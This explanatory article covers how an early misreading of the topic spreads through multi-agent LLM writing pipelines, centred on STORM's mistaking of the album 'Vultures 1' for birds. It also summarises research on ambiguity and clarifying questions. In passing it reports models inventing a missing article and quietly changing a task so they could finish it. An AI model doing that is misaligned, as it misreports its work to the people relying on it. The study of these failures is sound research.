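# How an early misreading of the task spreads through multi-agent LLM writing pipelines

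## What a multi-agent writing pipeline is and what it means to misread the task

A multi-agent writing pipeline is a system that produces a long document, such as an encyclopedia article or a research report, by passing the work through several language models in turn. One model might search the web, another plan the sections, another write them and another check the draft. Developers divide the work this way because a single model tends to do poorly when it writes a long article in one go. Each stage works from the output of the stage before it, so if the system mistakes the topic at the start, the later stages may research and write about the wrong thing, fluently and with real sources. STORM, a writing system from Stanford University, did this when it mistook the album *Vultures 1* for the animal.

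### Models, agents and handoffs

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. If that text, called the prompt, is a question, the model usually continues with an answer, and if it is a topic with instructions for an article, the model writes the article. An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and sometimes tools such as web search, and other agents may use its output. Agents in a pipeline can share the same model. In *DiffResearch* (2026), a system for drafting research reviews, nine agents run on the same type of model and differ mainly in what they must return. The agent that judges relevance returns only yes or no, while the one that summarizes can return a full draft.

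Some people use "agent" more strictly. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* reserves the word for systems in which the model directs its own steps and chooses its tools, and uses "workflow" for those in which a programmer has fixed the path in code. By that standard, many writing pipelines are workflows. The looser sense is more useful for tracing an error, because a wrong sentence passes from one model to the next in the same way whether a programmer or a model chose the path.

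A handoff is the point at which one agent's output passes to the next. (OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the word more narrowly, for a specialist agent taking over the conversation rather than doing one bounded job for a manager agent that stays in charge of the answer.) The output is usually text, such as a search query, a page of notes or an outline, and it is often condensed from something longer. Anthropic's account of its Research feature, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, describes agents that explore different aspects of a question in parallel and condense what they find for a lead agent. The receiving model has that text, its own instructions, any tools it can call and whatever it retained from training. If the notes are about the wrong subject, nothing in the handoff itself shows that they are.

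### Why the work comes in stages

*GEIS* (Zhang, Hu and Ou, 2026) describes several problems with having a model write a long article in a single pass. Models lose track of material in the middle of a long prompt. They also have to manage coverage, structure, accuracy and style all at once, with no checks along the way. Longer outputs leave more room for repetition and unsupported claims. Anthropic recommends splitting the job because it makes each call to the model an easier task. In one of its examples, a model writes an outline, the outline is checked against certain criteria, and only then does a model write the document. A verification gate is a check like this one, made at a handoff, that can flag or correct errors before the next agent starts.

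The split also copies the way people write. In *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, which introduced STORM, Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) took the idea of a pre-writing stage from Rohman, who in 1965 described it as the stage of discovery in the writing process. For an article, it means the research and outlining that come before drafting. To see what the outline contributes, they ran STORM without it. The share of names from the matching human-written article that also appeared in STORM's version fell from 14.1 to 7.4 percent. On a five-point scale, the score for relevance fell from 4.45 to 3.35 and coverage from 4.88 to 4.37, while organization hardly changed. So the outline seems to help more with relevance and coverage than with organization. If the outline is for the wrong subject, it presumably keeps the article on that subject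 just as effectively.

Suppose a user asks a multi-agent writing pipeline for an encyclopedia article on Mercury, the planet. The system first turns the request into a working description of the task. Research agents write search queries from that description and collect sources and notes. A planning agent writes an outline of headings and subheadings. Drafting agents, perhaps one for each section, write from the outline and the sources, and a reviewing agent sends weak parts back for revision.

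Real systems vary the order. *DiffResearch* classifies the user's intent and reformulates the query before planning, and treats the final judging stage as optional. *PaperOrchestra* (2026), which writes AI research papers, begins with an outline agent whose plan includes the literature search that another agent carries out. Zhang and colleagues' process first restates the objective, audience and constraints, and fills any gaps with explicit assumptions. All three systems therefore produce a text early on that determines what later agents look up and write.

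Most of these systems rely on retrieval-augmented generation, a technique that dates from 2020. Without retrieval, a model draws on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it retained from training, which is patchy for obscure or recent topics. With retrieval, the system first sends a query to a search engine or a document collection and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. The model then writes from those passages and cites them. Tying the text to retrieved documents is called grounding. Grounding helps a great deal with wrong facts but less with a wrong topic, because the search results depend on the query. A query about mercury in thermometers will return reliable pages on that subject even if the task was about another meaning of "mercury".

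### Two errors under one name

Researchers use "hallucination" for model output that is false, that the sources do not support, or that does not fit the request. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which conflict with facts about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the instructions or other text in the model's context. *HAD* (2025) uses a finer scheme that classes output on the wrong subject as a faithfulness hallucination, along with output of the wrong length or format. This is logical, but it groups an article about the wrong subject with one that is 200 words too long.

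Two pipelines could fail in different ways on the earlier request for an article on the planet Mercury. One writes about the planet but gives its diameter as 6,800 kilometers, when the true figure is about 4,880. This is a factual error, a false or unsupported claim about the right topic. The other writes about the metal, which is a misreading, an error about what the task or topic is. Its article explains that mercury is liquid at room temperature, freezes at about −39 °C and has the chemical symbol Hg. Each of these statements is true and can be cited to a sound chemistry reference, but none of them is useful to the person who asked for an article on the planet.

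*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) calls this kind of error intent hallucination. A query *q* contains a set of requirements, *C*(*q*), and an ideal response depends on those requirements alone. A model that hallucinates intent responds as though the query contained a different set, *Ĉ*(*q*), in which a requirement is missing or has been replaced. In the Mercury case, "about the planet" has become "about the metal". The system may still meet every other requirement (encyclopedic tone, full length, citations), so the finished article looks successful to anyone who does not have the request at hand.

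The definition covers milder failures too. *Beyond Facts* gives the example of a user asking for explorers from Spain who sailed around the globe. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, named Magellan, who was born in Portugal. Hao and colleagues call this omission, since the model ignored a condition. In another example, a user asks for a summary of an article without attaching one, and the model summarizes an article it made up. They call this misinterpretation, and mistaking the topic belongs in the same category.

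An ordinary fact check can miss an answer that fails the request, because it compares claims with the world and not with the request. Hao and colleagues fact-checked answers that had broken a condition of the question. By their definition of the figure, between 30 and 63.5 percent of GPT-4o's faulty answers were factually accurate, depending on the subject and the difficulty. Their remarks on how the figure changes with model size seem to treat it as the share that were inaccurate, which would make the range 36.5 to 70 percent. On either reading, a fact-checker would have passed a large share of the faulty answers. These were short answers from an older model, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems, but fact checks of newer models' answers have the same limitation.

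Citation checks can miss the same error. To score how verifiable STORM's articles were, Shao and colleagues had a small language model judge whether the cited passages supported each sentence. An article on the metal could get full marks on this check. They also scored relevance to the topic, which might expose the error if the scoring model read the topic correctly, and compared each article with the human-written Wikipedia article on the same subject, which would expose it. Outside a test, however, there is usually no such article, which is why the pipeline is needed.

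The two errors can also occur together. *RAPID* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving LK-99, a material that some researchers claimed was a superconductor. A writer agent takes LK-99 for a robotic arm and asks a "robot expert" agent for its parameters, and the expert replies that it typically has 6 to 7 degrees of freedom. No such arm exists, so the misreading leads to factual errors, which a fact-checker would have a fair chance of noticing. A misreading is hardest to spot when the mistaken subject is real and well documented, as mercury the metal is.

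If the user types only "Mercury", the request could mean the planet or the metal. Under a strict reading of Hao and colleagues' definition, an article on the metal breaks no requirement, but it is still the wrong article for a user who meant the planet. Gu and colleagues regard such requests as normal, describing writing intentions as "often general and ambiguous". It therefore makes sense to count any departure from the topic the user meant as a misreading, even though a careful human writer given the same few words would sometimes have had to guess or ask.

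### How an error travels

An error propagates when a later stage uses it as if it were correct. If a research agent wrongly records a planet's diameter as 6,800 kilometers and a drafting agent copies that number into the article, the error has propagated without growing.

The error can also grow. Suppose the drafting agent uses the wrong diameter to calculate the planet's density. The volume is then about 2.7 times too large, which gives a density of about 2.0 grams per cubic centimeter instead of 5.4. In the next paragraph, the agent may explain why Mercury has so little iron, although it actually has a very large iron core. Amplification is this growth in an error's extent or severity as work passes through the stages. Attenuation is the opposite. A reviewing agent can remove the error by looking up the diameter and correcting it, or reduce the error by just deleting the paragraph on iron.

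A misreading may start as a single wrong word in the task description, and it can affect more of the article than a wrong number can. If the description of an article on the planet Mercury says "metal", the research agents collect chemistry sources, the planning agent writes headings on mining, thermometers and poisoning, and no part of the finished article concerns the planet. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) states that a single early error "can propagate and amplify" through the research process. Its taxonomy of errors treats intent and propagation separately. Zhang and colleagues similarly write that a faulty paragraph near the beginning of a long article can affect later sections and become hard to detect once the document is complete. Both statements describe what can happen. How often it happens has to be measured, and the rate may differ between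 wrong numbers and wrong topics.

Not all current systems follow a fixed sequence. *Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts static workflows, whose subtasks developers set in advance, with dynamic ones, which revise their plan as results come in. Deep research agents now mostly use dynamic workflows, repeating a loop that *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) summarizes as "plan, retrieve, read, update, and synthesize". *AgentIR* (2026) reports that they often run more than 20 searches on one task. If an agent is researching the wrong topic, the search results in each round may reveal the mistake, but if they don't, the agent can build further on it.

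## How the STORM writing system mistook an album for an animal

*Vultures 1* is a 2024 hip-hop album by ¥$, the duo of Kanye West and Ty Dolla Sign. Gu and colleagues used it as a topic when they compared STORM with RAPID, their own writing system. They report that STORM mistook the topic for the animal and approached it from animal-related perspectives, which made both the research and the article useless.

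### The evidence for the case

The report comes from a comparison in which ten volunteers, educated to master's level, read pairs of articles on 20 randomly chosen topics, one from each system. On average, they found STORM's articles less relevant. Gu and colleagues suggest this may be because errors spread through the conversations between STORM's agents, and they cite the album mistake as an example from the volunteers' feedback. They describe the mistake in two sentences and do not quote the article or any of the steps that produced it.

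In the paper, Gu and colleagues do not name the model that made the mistake. For the automatic scoring, they ran every system on three models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3, but they do not say which of these wrote the articles that the volunteers read. The conference version, published in July 2025, repeats the passage without naming the model. Their project page has the code and the topics but no logs of the runs, so an outsider has to infer what STORM did with the album from the system's published algorithm.

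It is also unclear how Gu's team found out about the perspectives. The volunteers rated finished articles, which do not include STORM's perspectives. The team may have gone back to the intermediate files, or they may have inferred the perspectives from the amount of material about birds in the article.

The topic given to STORM may not have included the word "album". Gu and colleagues write the title as "Vultures 1 (album)", but they took their topics from the Wikipedia articles that people edited most in 2024, and the article on this album is titled *Vultures 1*. They may have added "(album)" for the reader, as they write "vultures (the animal)" in the same sentence. If so, STORM received only a common noun and a number, which makes the mistake easier to understand. If the topic did include "(album)", STORM wrote about an animal despite that label.

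### STORM, call by call

STORM writes an article through a series of calls to a language model, each consisting of a prompt and a reply. Shao and colleagues published the algorithm for the pre-writing stage and the wording of its prompts, so a reader can list what the model receives in each call.

Shao's team designed STORM this way after noticing that a model simply asked for research questions tends to produce basic ones that begin with "what", "when" or "where". They expected askers with different perspectives to ask more varied questions, and askers who could follow up on earlier answers to ask deeper ones. In their example, an event planner researching the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics might ask about transport and budgets, while a layperson would ask for general information. STORM therefore chooses who will ask the questions before it searches the web.

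In the first call, the model receives only the instructions and the title, and has to recommend Wikipedia pages on closely related subjects. It writes their addresses from memory, and a program fetches the tables of contents of the pages it can find. Bayer (2024), in *STORM*, a review for the Wikipedia newspaper *The Signpost*, retells an example in which the topic is the sustainability of large language models. The related pages might then be those on sustainable development and corporate social responsibility.

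The second call produces the perspectives. The model receives the title and the tables of contents and describes a group of Wikipedia editors who could write the article together, each with a different role or focus. One editor for the sustainability article is a social scientist, who will look at social and cultural sustainability. The program keeps the first *N* editors and adds a "basic fact writer", whose description is the same for every topic. Shao and colleagues set *N* to 5, for six editors in all.

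Each editor then interviews a simulated topic expert for at most *M* rounds, where *M* is also 5. Each round takes three model calls and a search. As the editor, the model writes one question based on the title, the editor's perspective and the interview so far. As the expert, it turns the title and the question into search queries. A program runs the queries and drops results from publishers that Wikipedia's editors have marked as unreliable. The expert then writes an answer from the title, the question and the remaining search results.

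The prompts for the queries and the answer leave out the perspective and the earlier rounds, so the editor's idea of the topic reaches the search engine only through the wording of each question. The filter doesn't catch a wrong topic either, because it screens pages by publisher, not subject.

With these settings, STORM asks at most (*N* + 1) × *M* = 6 × 5 = 30 questions, but an editor who runs out of questions ends the interview early by thanking the expert. Thirty full rounds would need 90 calls for the interviews alone, whereas Gu and colleagues counted an average of about 88 for a whole STORM article. Either some of their interviews ended early or they used lower settings than the original paper. They do not report their settings.

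After the interviews, the model drafts an outline from the title alone. Shao and colleagues designed this step to draw on the model's parametric knowledge, which usually supplies a general but organized framework. In the next call, the model uses the title, the draft and all the interviews to write the outline that STORM will use.

The remaining calls write the article. The interviews have produced a pool of sources that is usually too large to fit into one prompt. For each section, a program selects the sources closest in meaning to the headings, and the model writes the section from those, with citations. Shao's team do not print the prompt for the section-writing call, but they list the title among the inputs to the writing stage. Finally, the model removes repetition between the sections and adds a summary at the top.

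STORM passes the title itself to every pre-writing call, whereas *DiffResearch* begins by rewriting the request. None of STORM's printed prompts includes an instruction to establish what the title refers to.

### The album in the same calls

The table below reconstructs how the album may have gone through these calls. Only the animal-related perspectives and the useless article come from Gu and colleagues. The other outputs are examples of what a model might write if it thought *Vultures 1* was about birds.

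| Call | What the model receives | Possible output for *Vultures 1* |
|---|---|---|
| Related topics | Title | Wikipedia pages on vultures, condors and scavengers |
| Perspectives | Title, tables of contents of those pages | An ornithologist, a conservationist, a wildlife vet |
| Question | Title, perspective, interview so far | "Why did vulture numbers collapse in South Asia?" |
| Search queries | Title, question | "vulture decline South Asia cause" |
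| Answer | Title, question, search results | A correct account of poisoning by diclofenac, a painkiller that farmers gave to cattle |
| Draft outline | Title | Headings on diet and habitat, or possibly on recording and track listing |
| Refined outline | Title, draft outline, all interviews | Headings on biology and conservation |
| Sections | Headings, matching sources, presumably the title | Fluent sections about birds, with sound citations |

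All the prompts that Shao and colleagues print for these calls have a field for the title, so the model received the words *Vultures 1* each time. STORM therefore did not lose the request, as a pipeline might if one agent summarized it poorly for the next. But more and more of the text around the title was about birds. When the model wrote search queries, it also had a question about vultures in South Asia, which makes sense without the title.

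The model can follow two instructions that look like safeguards and still write about the wrong subject. The editor's questions have to relate to the topic, but a question about dying vultures does so if the model has misread the topic as birds. The gathered information has to support every sentence of the expert's answer, but an answer based on a page about diclofenac meets that requirement too. The expert's prompt also describes the search results as "related information" from the start, which gives the model no particular cue to check whether they are.

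The five generated perspectives account for up to 25 of the 30 questions. The other five come from the basic fact writer, whose description doesn't mention birds, so those questions can repeat the mistake only if the model misreads the title again. An obvious first question for this writer is what *Vultures 1* is. A web search for the answer would very probably have found the album, even though Gu and colleagues excluded each topic's Wikipedia page from the results so that no system could copy it.

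The draft outline was another chance to get the topic right, because that call uses nothing from the earlier ones. Shao and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1.0, which makes word choice partly random. If Gu's team did the same, the model could have interpreted the title as birds in one call and as an album in another. It would then have had to fit headings on recording and track listing to interviews that were mostly about birds. Since the article still failed, the model either never wrote such headings, dropped them later, or filled them with material about birds.

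The perspectives also strongly affect how much STORM reads. When Shao's team removed them from the question prompt but kept the number of questions the same, the average number of different sources fell from about 100 to 54. The experiment didn't test misread titles, but if the perspectives are those of an ornithologist, a conservationist and a vet, the extra sources will presumably cover more aspects of vultures.

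A person watching the run could have caught the mistake early. Bayer notes that the online version of STORM shows the interviews while it generates the article. Anyone who had asked for an article about a hip-hop album would have questioned why an ornithologist was involved. The RAPID code can process a batch of topics from a file. If Gu's team ran STORM that way too, probably nobody saw the interviews until the article was finished.

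### Where the misreading entered

Gu and colleagues attribute the misreading to the way STORM collects information, which they describe as "relying solely on LLM-driven dialogue". That description is inaccurate, because the expert answers from web pages. Shao and colleagues describe it on their project page as a question-answering component with retrieval. Gu and colleagues also say that STORM uses retrieval to build its outline, and they connected all the systems in their comparison to Google, with five results per query.

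Gu and colleagues give a better explanation in their introduction, where they write that agents interpret an ambiguous request using only the model's internal knowledge, so they can go wrong at the very beginning. This fairly describes STORM before its first search. The call for related topics uses only the title. The call for perspectives adds some text from outside the model, but that text comes from pages the model chose.

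They also say that a first outline written from a model's internal knowledge may contain misconceptions, which can get worse as the writing goes on. This is a reasonable concern about STORM's draft outline, but it cannot explain the animal-related perspectives, because STORM drafts the outline after the interviews and uses the draft only in the call that refines it.

The search results cannot explain the perspectives either. They influence the answers, the later questions in the same interview, the outline and the sections, but the algorithm never revises the perspectives. If STORM did produce animal-related perspectives, the problem must have arisen in one of the first two calls, assuming Gu's team ran the published algorithm. They probably did, since they based most of RAPID's code on STORM's. The first call is the more probable source. If the model had recommended pages on other hip-hop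 albums, the second call would have received headings about singles and chart positions, and the model would have had little reason to invent an ornithologist.

The model may instead have understood the title but got an address wrong. It has to write the addresses of related pages from memory, and an address ending in "Vultures" might well lead to the page about the bird. The next call would then have received headings on feeding and conservation, along with a title that seemed to match them. The perspectives would look the same as if the model had misread the title, and without a log there is no way to tell which error occurred. Either error would come before the first web search.

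Searching the web does not guarantee sources on the right subject, however. Bayer had STORM write an article on the German Press Council, a subject with few good sources in English. The references were mostly solid, but they included one page each on Luxembourg's press council, the German Ethics Council, and Germany and the UN Security Council. Bayer blames the search engine more than the model, and adds that the simulated experts failed to catch the wrong pages. Search results may therefore have made the album error worse, although they cannot have started it.

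Gu and colleagues use the album to argue for the design of RAPID, a competitor to STORM that starts with a web search to find out what the title means. They write that STORM's lower relevance "may be attributed" to errors spreading through its conversations, but they state the misreading itself as a fact. The misreading is easy to believe, because STORM's algorithm allows it and a volunteer would hardly confuse an article about birds with one about a hip-hop album. Their explanation of how it happened is weaker, because it gets STORM's use of search wrong and they published nothing from the run to support it.

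### The robotic arm

The example of LK-99 as a robotic arm comes from a diagram at the start of the same paper. The diagram is best understood as an illustration of how one agent could pass a misreading to another, rather than a second recorded case, because Gu and colleagues do not name a model or a run for it, and part of the dialogue is an ellipsis. In the diagram, a model that writes the article directly, with no other agents, also calls LK-99 a kind of robotic arm.

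When STORM actually wrote about LK-99, in Shao and colleagues' own evaluation, it got the subject right. It used GPT-3.5 for most of the research and GPT-4 for the article. One sentence describes how the physicist Sinéad Griffin studied LK-99 with supercomputer simulations, and a Wikipedia editor who reviewed the article wanted to know more about her analysis. Another sentence strangely compares "LK-9" with the video game *Battlefield 2042* and cites a guide to the game's graphics settings, but the article as a whole is about the material.

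Digressions of this kind were common. On their project page, Shao and colleagues name red herrings, meaning irrelevant content and shaky links between facts, as STORM's main problem. The editors mentioned unrelated material 11 times in their comments, second only to emotional or biased language, which they mentioned 12 times. Shao and colleagues do not list articles on the wrong subject among the major issues, though the editors reviewed STORM's articles on only 20 topics.

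One of those articles was about an album, *Speak Now (Taylor's Version)*. An editor thought the article was biased towards Taylor Swift but good at summarizing the key points. Shao's team chose Wikipedia articles for this evaluation that were created or heavily edited after the models' training. A topic that is recent, or is an album, is therefore not enough to make STORM misread a title. But "LK-99" has no everyday meaning that STORM could mistake for the topic, and *Speak Now (Taylor's Version)* includes the singer's first name, while *Vultures 1* is just the ordinary word for a bird and a number.

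## Why the first stage misreads a topic

The word "vultures" has a familiar meaning that a model can settle on before looking anything up. A misreading can also start with a name the model has never seen, a request that leaves out something essential, or an instruction that one agent words too briefly for the next. In any of these cases the system could ask what the user meant, but in tests most models rarely do.

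### When the familiar meaning is the wrong one

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how strong a clue must be to overcome a familiar meaning. Suppose a model is given the title *Vultures 1* and assigns a starting probability, called a prior, of 0.95 to the user meaning the animal and 0.05 to an album that wasn't in its training data. The numbers in this example are invented, and a language model doesn't keep a list of meanings with probabilities beside them, but the arithmetic holds for any reader who starts with a strong expectation.

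It is easiest to work with odds. The prior odds of the album are 0.05 / 0.95, or 1 to 19. Each clue multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(clue | album) / P(clue | animal)

Here P(clue | album) is the probability of seeing the clue if the user means the album. The album becomes more probable than the animal only when the ratio is above 19. For the album to become as probable as the animal was before the clue, the ratio has to reach 19 × 19 = 361.

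Perhaps half of the people who want the album would add the label "(album)", while only one in 1,000 of those who want the bird would add it by mistake. The ratio is 0.5 / 0.001 = 500, which is enough on its own. Now suppose there is no label, and the agent searches for the exact title and finds an album of that name as the top result. The probability of this result might be 0.9 if the user means the album, and 0.05 if the user means the bird, since an album would have to share the title by coincidence. The ratio is 18, which is just short of enough.

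| Clue | P(clue given album) | P(clue given animal) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the album afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.05 |
| Label "(album)" | 0.5 | 0.001 | 500 | 0.963 |
| Top search result is an album | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 0.486 |
| Both, if the search leaves out the label | – | – | 9,000 | 0.998 |

The search result shows that the album exists, but not that the user wants it, so the model remains almost undecided. A second page about the same album would add little, since an album with one page on the web usually has several. The wording of the search matters more. A search for "vulture habitat" returns pages about birds whichever meaning the user had in mind, so its likelihood ratio is about 1 and the prior doesn't change. STORM chose its perspectives before any search, so at most it had the label to correct the prior.

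The model's prior of 0.95 for birds presumably comes from how often the word means a bird in its training text. That prior would be reasonable if 19 in 20 people who typed this title wanted birds, but people who want an article about birds have no reason to type a "1" after the name.

There is some evidence that models favor familiar subjects. Hao and colleagues read faulty answers to factual questions and noticed that models tended to choose famous subjects even when these broke a condition of the question. Often the model output a caveat that its answer might not fit, then gave the answer anyway. Hao and colleagues give examples but no rate, and their explanation, that models overgeneralize from subjects common in the training text, is a guess.

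Requests with several meanings are common. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) sampled 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which annotators have written out the possible readings of each question. They found that 575 were ambiguous, with an average of about 4.3 readings each. "Who is Ben Stone?" could refer to several unrelated characters, and the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on the version. When models correctly judged a question to be ambiguous, they attributed the ambiguity to a shared name more often than people did. So models seem alert to shared names, but presumably only if they have come across more than one thing with the same name.

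### A name newer than the training data

A model has no information about names that appeared after its training cutoff unless someone supplies it. In the example above, the album had a prior of 0.05 because the model reserved some probability for things missing from its training data. If it had reserved only 0.0001, the label "(album)" would have raised the album's probability to just 0.048. If it had reserved nothing, no clue could have raised the probability, because zero times any ratio is zero. The model would then have to explain the label some other way, for instance as an album of vulture photographs.

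Gu and colleagues chose articles revised in 2024 to get material more recent than the usual training cutoffs. This doesn't guarantee that a topic is new to a model, because editors also revise articles on old subjects. The album *Vultures 1* did come out in 2024, but the model that misread its title is unknown, so an outsider can't check whether the training data covered it.

If a new name contains no familiar word, the model has less information to guess from. Gu and colleagues include a diagram in which a model mistakes the material LK-99 for a robotic arm, and they attribute the mistake to insufficient internal knowledge. The model may have guessed a robot because letters followed by a number look like a product code.

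### Conditions that go missing

Sometimes the user leaves out a detail that would have made the request clear. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected requests from three junior researchers who used a deep research agent for two weeks and reworded their requests when an answer was unsatisfactory. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first attempts, 45 percent lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a place, 37 percent lacked a precise term, and 33 percent lacked a preference about the answer. The sample includes only requests that had to be reworded, so it shows what people leave out but not how often.

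Wen's team then removed the same kinds of information from the questions in three test sets and gave the incomplete questions to three agents. One agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the other two used smaller models trained for deep research. Another model scored the answers against the requirements of the complete question. On one test set, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.610 to 0.215 when all three kinds of information were missing, and the other two agents' scores also fell by more than 60 percent. On the other two sets, scores fell by 26 to 53 percent. The two agents that cited sources were answering a different question, but the share of cited documents that supported their claims did not change significantly.

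In one example, the complete question was about the nets that the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* uses to trap its prey. When Wen's team replaced the species name with "a fungus", the agent also discussed structures in the fruiting bodies of quite different fungi, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. The species can't be identified from "a fungus", so part of the drop reflects lost information rather than poor judgment.

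When the user's request lacked details, a smaller share of the words in the agents' search queries came from the request. In most cases, a larger share came from outside the request, the earlier queries and the retrieved pages. Wen and colleagues attribute those words to parametric knowledge, which would mean that the agents filled the gaps with whatever their training made most likely.

Models also ignore conditions that the user did state. Hao and colleagues built FaithQA, a set of 20,068 requests, to measure this and how models handle missing material. In 5,000 of the requests, the model has to answer a factual question or write a story or poem while meeting several conditions. In the rest, it has to compare or assess several texts, one of which is missing. A good response points out the gap or declines the task.

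They tested seven models from 2024 on samples of 150 requests for each category and level of difficulty. To score an answer, GPT-4o split the request into its conditions, weighted them by importance and judged whether the answer met each one. On 1,000 answers that people also scored, this method came closer to the human scores than asking a model for a rating, with a mean squared error of 0.50 against 4.72. However, GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, so it scored some of its own answers.

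On the factual questions, the share of answers that met every condition ranged from 20 percent for Mistral-7B to 57 percent for Llama 3 70B, with GPT-4o at 49 percent. Results were much worse when a text was missing. GPT-4o gave a perfect response 6 to 12 percent of the time, depending on the task, and no model did better than 29 percent on any of these tasks. Some models made up the missing article. Others changed the task so they could finish it. When asked how well a response answered a query using an article, they assessed how well the response summarized the article.

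In Hao and colleagues' figures for factual questions, the share of perfect answers fell in 16 of the 21 comparisons between easy and hard questions. They write that the share "consistently declines" as conditions are added, but Llama 3 70B, for example, did better on the hard questions about culture and history. More important for a writing pipeline, models broke conditions about the subject or the action more often than conditions about place, time or quantity, especially in open-ended tasks. A wrong subject makes an article useless to the person who requested it, while a wrong date range may not.

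Zhan and colleagues similarly distinguish deep research agents that neglect a restriction from those whose searches deviate from what the user wanted. For example, an agent that ignores the word "full-time" when searching for jobs has neglected a restriction.

### A short instruction from another agent

When a lead agent assigns work to helpers, they can misread the task even if the lead agent has understood the user. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, June 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Research feature, in which a lead agent breaks the user's question into parts and writes an instruction for each helper. At first, Anthropic let the lead agent write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". These were often so vague that helpers misinterpreted the task or repeated each other's searches. In one case, a helper explored the 2021 car chip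 shortage while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

The instruction fits either reading. It doesn't specify a time period, a kind of scope limit that Wen's researchers often left out. The lead agent may have been able to infer the period from the user's question, but each helper has its own context window, the text a model can take in at one time. If a helper receives only the instruction, it has much the same prior expectations as the lead agent but fewer clues. In that version of the system, the lead agent also had to wait for the helpers to finish and couldn't redirect them as they worked.

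In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic says each helper needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. Its account is good evidence that vague delegation causes misreadings in a working product, but Anthropic doesn't report how often helpers misread their instructions before or after it started supplying these details.

### Answering instead of asking

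A model that noticed the ambiguity could ask about it. Su and Cardie tested noticing and asking separately in ten models, with GPT-4.1 among the newest. Most models recognized the majority of ambiguous questions, often 60 to 80 percent, when asked whether a question was ambiguous. When they were simply told to answer the questions, they typically did so more than 95 percent of the time. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions.

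Su and Cardie conclude that models recognize ambiguity but don't show it, perhaps because training rewards responses that look helpful. The claim that models don't show it is well supported, but the claim that they recognize it is less certain, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. Some of their correct judgments may just reflect a tendency to say "ambiguous".

Retrieved passages made the models even less likely to ask. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that may have the same explanation. Each of its 210 questions described a little-known subject using only features it shared with a famous one. The agent could search the web or put yes-or-no questions to a simulated user who had the distinguishing details. With both options, GPT-5 was the best of 17 models, with 13.73 percent correct. It scored 9.52 percent with search alone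 but 25.24 percent with questions alone, which suggests that having something to search may discourage a model from asking.

GPT-5 could answer 67.88 percent of the questions when it received all the details at the start. Deng and colleagues blame overconfidence for most of the gap. GPT-5's results give that some support, since its accuracy doubled from 20 to 40 percent in a test that forced it to ask eight questions before answering. Claude Sonnet 4 gained much less, and in most of its failures it had searched and asked questions but still chose the wrong subject. These accuracy figures don't carry over to ordinary requests, because Deng's team deliberately wrote questions that a search could not settle.

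Newer models ask somewhat more often. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, when all three kinds of information were missing, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13 to 18 percent of cases, depending on the test set. In 55 to 74 percent it went ahead with no sign of noticing a gap, and in the rest it stated an assumption and continued. When only one kind of information was missing, it asked less than 10 percent of the time. The two smaller agents almost never asked. None of the agents had been told that requests might be incomplete, and agents in a writing pipeline normally aren't told either.

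*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models in these studies as agents that operate a web browser. A separate model played 44 users. It rewrote each of 74 tasks in a user's own words, often leaving out information, and answered any questions the agent asked. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent. None of the other seven models asked one in more than 5 percent of cases.

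Only 24 percent of the 609 questions that the nine models asked across all the tasks concerned a requirement the user had left out. Average task completion fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the rewritten ones, but failing to ask explains only some of the lost points. In 59.9 percent of the cases that lost points, the agent had acted on what the user asked for and still got something wrong.

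A gap in the task may also not be visible at the start. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, gave agents 300 programming and database tasks, each with several gaps or contradictions. One task, for example, asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents could ask a simulated person questions. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps and contradictions, Gemini 3.1 Pro 59 percent and GPT-5.4 23 percent. On the programming tasks, no model asked about more than 36 percent.

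Trinh's team then gave Claude Opus 4.6 the descriptions of the database tasks without access to the databases, and its figure fell from 61 to 11 percent. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because they were often visible in the wording, but most of the other gaps became apparent only once the model had started work. The first agent in a writing pipeline is in a similar position if it has to describe the task or choose perspectives before anyone has run a search.

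## How search, parallel interviews and the outline build on a wrong reading

An agent that has taken the title *Vultures 1* for a bird has no reason to look up what the title means, though a single search for the exact title would probably turn up the album and correct the mistake. The agent searches for facts about birds, and the pages it finds lead to more questions about birds. Other agents may do the same in parallel, and the system then outlines the article around their notes. Language models also tend to keep to conclusions they reached early. Most of the evidence for these effects comes from topics that the system read correctly or from ordinary chats, so their strength in a misread article is largely inferred.

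### Reliable pages on the wrong subject

Suppose one of STORM's simulated editors asks what vultures eat. The search returns a reliable page on scavenging, and the expert's answer mentions that vultures have extremely acidic stomachs. The editor then asks whether the acid protects them from disease, and a second search returns another reliable page. Every answer is accurate and has a source. Only the title, with its unexplained "1", might suggest a misreading.

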